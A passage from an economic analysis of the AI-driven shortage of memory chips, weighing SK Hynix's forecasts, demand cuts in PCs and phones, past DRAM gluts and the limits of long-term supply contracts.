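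Designers are also learning to use less memory. Nvidia, for example, may move from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks of HBM. SK Hynix argues that this would change little. A twelve-layer stack of HBM4 with 3 gigabytes on each die holds 36 gigabytes, and an eight-layer stack of HBM4E would hold 32 if each die had 4. The company sees the change as a way for customers to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and it has not lowered its HBM forecast.

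That reply is convincing while there is too little memory for all the accelerators, because any chips saved on one go into another. It weakens as the shortage eases. Once customers can equip all the accelerators they have power and buildings for, a method that cuts the memory in each one by 10% reduces their memory orders. Savings of this kind are therefore unlikely to end the shortage in 2027, but they could bring its end forward from 2030 to 2028 or 2029.

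High prices have already driven away some buyers of PCs and phones. Micron expects unit sales of both to fall in 2026, possibly by more than 10%, and Samsung expects demand for memory in these devices to adjust in 2027. In the model above, a 10% cut in the memory used by everything except servers would remove nearly 4% of total demand, enough to end the 2027 shortage even if server demand grew by 40%. But if server demand kept growing at that rate, the market would be about 3% short again in 2028, and each further 10% cut would remove a smaller share of total demand. SK Hynix is therefore right that AI can outweigh the decline in PCs and phones, if AI keeps growing as fast as the company expects.

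The memory boom of 2017 and 2018 supports the sceptics. Cloud companies bought so much memory in those years that DRAM prices more than doubled from their 2016 level. Late in 2018 those companies paused purchases to use up their stocks, and by the end of 2019 the contract price of a standard chip had fallen by about two-thirds. This glut developed even though demand for computing kept growing throughout. The present expansion is similarly vulnerable to a glut, because two groups of new fabs will reach substantial output within about two years of each other.

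The makers reply that contracts have changed the business. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that boom and bust is giving way, "for now", to something closer to a business of contracts and limited supply. Kwak also told investors that this period of growth differed from earlier ones.

Solar panel makers tried the same remedy during a shortage in the 2000s, signing long contracts for polysilicon, their main raw material. Many promised to pay whether or not they took delivery. When the price collapsed, buyers renegotiated or defaulted. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay the supplier Hemlock about $793 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year. Microsoft or Google could honour a bad contract far more easily than a struggling panel maker. An AI company that depends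 on new investment might not be able to, and deposits cover only about a fifth of Micron's contracted sales.

Even if every customer pays, the contracts will not prevent a glut in the rest of the market. Suppose makers produce 100 units and have promised 60 under long-term agreements. If total demand falls by 10 units, the contract customers still have to pay for their 60, and everyone else wants only 30 of the remaining 40. Makers would be left with a quarter of their uncontracted memory and would probably cut its price sharply, while cloud companies kept paying at least their contract minimums. Small PC makers and people who build their own computers, who had the lowest priority during the shortage, could then be among the first to get cheap memory again.
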